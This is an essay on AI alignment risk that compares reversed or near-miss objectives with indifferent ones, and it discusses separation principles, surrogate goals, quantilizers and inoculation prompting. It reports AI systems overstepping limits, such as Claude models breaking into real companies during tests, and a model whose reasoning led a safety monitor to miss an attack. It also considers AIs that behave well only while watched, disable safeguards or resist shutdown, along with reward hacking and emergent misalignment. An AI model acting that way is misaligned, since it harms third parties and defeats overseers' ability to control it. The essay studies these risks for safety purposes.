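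Reversals are usually easier to notice than distortions. Anyone who read the flipped GPT-2's output would have known something was wrong, whereas the people checking the summaries that copied whole sentences liked them. Similarly, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

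Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 serious errors is a complete reversal, and that developers miss 1 in 1,000 reversals but 1 in 10 other errors. Out of a million errors, 10 reversals and 99,000 others survive, so the share that are reversals falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. That is still 100 times Tomasik's threshold of one in a million, which applies to someone who counts only suffering and expects very little of it from an indifferent AI. To get below the threshold, developers would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 100,000 reversals.

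A reversed AI may be harder to recognize than the example assumes. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might behave well until they stopped, and if a sign error were introduced after testing, people might never test the reversed AI.

These cases also don't show what any of the errors would do in an AI that searched the whole range of possible futures. The GPT-2 run optimized passages of about twenty words, and the Claude models were looking for a piece of text. In a far more powerful AI, giving outsiders too little weight could be as deadly as giving them none.

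## What each view implies for AI design and research priorities

People who think a near miss can be worse than a paperclip maximizer worry most about reversed objectives. On their view, a more accurate description of human values makes a reversal worse. One way to reduce the danger is to build an AI that contains no such description, which Yudkowsky proposed as part of his principle of separation from hyperexistential risk.

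### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

Under this principle, an AI's design should be many steps away from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep the same distance from designs that would cause extinction, because he thinks they can't. An AI powerful enough to save the world would probably destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay well away from them.

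An AI that holds a full description of human values, V, breaks the rule, since one changed sign would turn it into the worst AI possible. Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy:

U = V + W

W makes one harmless event count as the worst thing that could happen. In his example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular number on it, one too long for anyone to write by chance. If a fault reversed U, the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Similarly, someone trying to blackmail the AI would threaten to write the number.

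He doesn't think the decoy would last. The AI would realize that such a paper is likely to exist only because W singles it out, so it could prevent the supposed catastrophe by leaving W out of the objective of any successor it builds. V would then be unprotected again.

Yudkowsky then tries a decoy event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. This gives the AI a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen. But if W is weighted too heavily, the AI neglects people to prevent the event, and if it is weighted too lightly, a reversed AI prefers torment.

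A rough calculation shows how hard this could be. Suppose the event is the formation of a five-gram pebble of a certain shape, and a reversed AI turns all its matter into either pebbles or tormented minds, whichever is worse per kilogram. If each mind takes 70 kilograms of matter, a pebble must count for more than 1/14,000 of a tormented mind for the AI to make pebbles instead. A weight that small would hardly affect the priorities of an AI working as intended. If a mind takes only one gram, a pebble must count for more than five tormented minds, so an AI working as intended would let five people suffer to prevent one pebble.

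Yudkowsky prefers not to give early AIs a complete description of human values, especially the parts about things worse than death. He has in mind an AI built for limited tasks that avoids affecting the world in ways its operators have not approved. A sign flip could still make it deadly, but its objective would not lead it to torment people. He also suggests that people who label training examples should give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

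The flipped GPT-2 shows why this might help. If its labelers had given all unacceptable text, from clumsy to obscene, the same lowest rating, the flipped reward would not have favored obscene text over clumsy text.

Yudkowsky warns that some simple fault might still lead an AI trained this way to the full V. That concern is greater for language models because they learn about torture from their training text. Developers can't easily prevent this, even though they can keep torture out of what they reward.

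### What separation costs

The principle is a reason to avoid ambitious value learning, in which an AI infers everything people value and then acts on it. Even the goal "learn all human values" violates the principle, because an AI that knows enough to find the best outcome according to V can also find the worst.

Grace's case for near misses relies on this kind of learning, since she expects more data to bring an AI's values closer to ours. If she is right, separation means giving up a future that might be nearly as good as intended in order to prevent an accident that careful engineering might prevent with less sacrifice. Someone who thinks value is fragile expects to lose much less through separation, because they don't expect a first attempt at V to be good enough.

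Giving death and torment the same label has another drawback, even for people who fear torment most. The AI has no reason to prefer one to the other, so if those are its only options, it will choose whichever suits its task. It might also use workers or simulations that suffer, as an indifferent AI might. Yudkowsky's restriction on unapproved effects would have to prevent this.

### Planning for failure

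Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes should be easier than bringing about one particular good outcome. He proposes "fail-safe" measures meant to reduce suffering if people lose control of an AI.

One proposal is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the switch would have to happen in the right circumstances. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which credits Caspar Oesterheld with a version of this idea, suggests writing both goals into a single conditional objective. The AI might then have no reason to resist the switch, because switching would be part of its objective.

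Gloor also proposes dummy goals for AIs that researchers are still testing. A dummy goal should be easy to program, demanding enough to reveal the AI's abilities, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes too powerful to stop. The tests that led Claude models to break into real companies used nearly the opposite kind of goal, since an AI that has to find a secret text on someone else's computer can succeed by breaking in.

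A third proposal, from Gloor, is for researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress in alignment is less likely to produce them. For example, researchers could study whether an explicit list of values is more likely to go badly wrong than an instruction to work out what people would want after reflection, and then develop the safer method.

Some safeguards against suffering conflict with Yudkowsky's separation principle. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests both a "never cause suffering" term in the AI's objective and a separate neural network that detects suffering and shuts the AI down. If a sign flip reversed the objective term, the AI would be rewarded for causing suffering. A reversed detector would shut the AI down at the wrong times and protect nobody, but it wouldn't steer the AI toward causing suffering. Designers who accept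 the principle should therefore prefer to put knowledge of suffering in parts of the system that can only stop the AI.

An AI may have a reason to disable any safeguard that gets in the way of its goal. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* treats this as the central difficulty. It also suggests tripwires that shut the AI down, for example if it takes a fake opportunity to gain power through extortion. A superintelligent AI might recognize the trap.

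### Harmless targets for threats

Surrogate goals, such as an aversion to Baumann's platinum sphere, act as decoys for extortion threats, and they also have to be weighted precisely. Suppose an AI would hand over up to 100 units of resources to stop a rival from hurting people. If it would give up 101 to prevent the sphere, the rival does slightly better by threatening to make the sphere, and nobody suffers if the AI refuses. If it would give up only 50, the rival still threatens people. If it would give up 500, the rival can demand five times as much as it could by threatening people.

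This decoy may be more stable than Yudkowsky's piece of paper. If the AI deleted its aversion to the sphere, the rival would threaten people instead, and the AI would save only one unit. But setting the weight at 101 requires knowing how the rival compares the two threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as one of two main obstacles.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), treats surrogate goals as one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Without such an arrangement, each might bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource before learning that the other had done the same.

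DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a seemingly sensible ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from ever adopting a surrogate goal if a war killed everyone who could give approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people. An AI that expects failed negotiations to do little harm might also make higher demands, which would give others a reason to refuse the arrangement.

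### Choosing from the better options

Another safeguard limits how hard the AI optimizes, whatever its objective. Turner's example uses an AI of this kind, called a quantilizer. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in its position, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

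Because it keeps only a fraction q of the original probability, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore

chance of disaster ≤ (chance of disaster from ordinary behaviour) / q

If q is 1 percent and ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a billion times, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in ten million times, however wrong its objective is. If the objective's sign were flipped, the quantilizer would choose from the worst 1 percent of ordinary actions. Some of those might be cruel, but ordinary behaviour is very unlikely to include causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

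The railway example with a million settings and 10,000 wrong scores shows the difference. The AI that always took the highest score did no better than a random objective, with an expected human value of 0.50. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of settings has 10,000 to choose from. About 1,000 of them have wrong scores above 0.9, and the other 9,000 really are worth 0.9. Its expected human value is

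0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The protection is weaker when ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. Suppose q is 1 percent and people would release an unsafe AI one time in a hundred. If the quantilizer's objective scores that action highest, it could choose it every time. The protection also weakens when the quantilizer makes many separate choices. At the same q, a disaster that takes three particular actions in a row could become a million times as likely as before. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, if the quantilizer can compare them.

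A quantilizer is also less capable than a maximizer. It will rarely find a brilliant plan that people would almost never think of, and lowering q makes such plans more likely but allows more harm. If an objective is nearly right in every situation, a quantilizer does less good than a maximizer would. It is more useful when the objective might be badly wrong about rare, extreme options, but using one doesn't stop another developer from building a maximizer.

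### Steering models away from malice

These proposals mostly concern AIs with explicit objectives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* deals with trained language models, and says that if AIs do end up misaligned, indifference is preferable to malice. The organization used to focus on measuring traits that could lead to s-risks, but now puts more work into understanding how traits such as spite and sadism emerge in training and how to prevent them.

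One of its methods is inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. In a simple test described on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

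The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that Anthropic used it successfully against misalignment caused by reward hacking. But prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, so a malicious character might be one prompt away, which is uncomfortably close by Yudkowsky's standard. A 2026 version adds safe examples with varied prompts, which in tests reduced this leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data.

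Removing openly harmful examples from training wouldn't be enough. In another study on the organization's research page, GPT-4.1 learned only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. It then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 percent of unrelated test questions.

### Which side of the peak?

A simple model reproduces Tomasik's curve, in which near-miss risk peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. Let x run from 0, for no research, to 1, for perfect research. Suppose x is the chance that research points an AI toward human values, and also the separate chance that it then gets them right. The chance of a near miss is

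x × (1 − x)

It peaks at 1/4 when x is 1/2, so research increases the risk until it is halfway to perfect.

This assumes that AIs would otherwise have nothing to do with human values. Byrnes's reply to the dartboard worry was that developers will aim at human wishes anyway. If ordinary development does this with probability t, the chance of a near miss becomes

(t + (1 − t) × x) × (1 − x)

When t is 1/4, the peak moves back to x = 1/3. When t is 1/2 or more, research reduces the risk from the start.

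Current language models suggest that t is high, though they are only indirect evidence about the goals of more powerful AIs. A better test would compare how AIs fail after different amounts of alignment work. If little work produced AIs that ignored people and more work produced AIs that deliberately hurt them, research would be on the rising side. If more work made both kinds of failure rarer, it would be on the falling side. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes measuring traits that make current AIs more likely to contribute to s-risks. Repeating these measurements as training methods improve could reveal the trend.

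A small amount of good data repaired GPT-4o, and newer Claude models behave better than older ones. Both cases look like the range where near misses become rarer as x rises, but people could still correct those systems. Counting near misses could also be misleading, because reversals do more harm when an AI understands human values better. If the average harm from a near miss grows in proportion to x, the first formula becomes x² × (1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3. Near misses could then become rarer for a while as the expected harm from them kept rising.

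Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should do less alignment research. His curve leaves out suffering from other causes and all the good that a well-aligned AI could do. He suspects that research on avoiding near misses would help more than changing the total amount of alignment work. Gloor similarly says his organization focused too much at first on whether AI safety as a whole helps people who want to reduce suffering. He thinks the field is broad enough to include work that does.

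Much safety work is useful whether an AI's objectives are slightly or grossly misaligned. Ways to detect errors or switch off an AI would help against a paperclip maximizer as well as an AI that creates minds but gets them wrong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious characters probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. The worry that slight misalignment is worse applies mainly to research that makes AIs better at representing human values without making mistakes easier to catch.

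### A climb to Armageddon

A different argument targets safety measures more broadly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

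1. A serious AI failure will happen, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle with an implausible conclusion, but they find it surprisingly hard to solve.

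Their argument is about how powerful an AI is when it fails, not how close its objective is to the intended one. They note that once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. Likewise, if extinction is the worst an AI can do, more power makes its failure no worse once it can kill everyone. They doubt that extinction is the worst outcome, because an AI could also torture people for eternity. Once AI can cause extinction, their argument therefore matters mainly to people who think some outcomes are worse than extinction.

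Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect reliability takes far more precision than destruction does. Even if safety kept pace on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

Others hope to make failure less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues see the same obstacles to this approach, but they concede that handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall, so a higher fall might do less harm. Gloor's backup goals are like these handles because they are meant to limit the harm from failure.

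The third reply is to count all the harm, not just the harm from the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village means the first successful attack is a bigger one, but saving it is still obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that an early AI disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

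That possibility is crucial to their conclusion. If people keep building more powerful AI after the early failure, they suffer that failure and may suffer the later one too. The first premise is also very strong. Suppose that without safety measures a failure that does one unit of harm is certain, while with them there is a chance p of a failure that does D units. Safety measures reduce expected harm when

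p × D < 1

If the later failure would be 1,000 times as bad, its probability must fall below 1 in 1,000. That is difficult, but it is impossible only if one assumes that failure is certain.

No journal seems to have published a direct reply to the paper by Cappelen and colleagues. When someone posted its abstract on a forum, one reader called it an excellent point that also applied to their own alignment proposals. Another asked whether it assumed its conclusion. A reader who had skimmed the paper objected that it overlooks pausing AI development, which in the climber's case would mean stopping the climb.

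*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, contains a related argument that preventing small accidents could remove the warnings people need before they will support a ban on advanced AI. The journal *Philosophy of AI* published a set of replies to the paper, and the three answered them in December 2025.

Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that safety techniques may have sped up AI development by making AI more useful to customers. But they doubt that letting people come to serious harm is permissible for the sake of a ban that may never happen. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and a large one might come too late. They also warn that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no useful accident. The break-ins by Claude models gave at least some warning without anyone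 having to abandon safety work.
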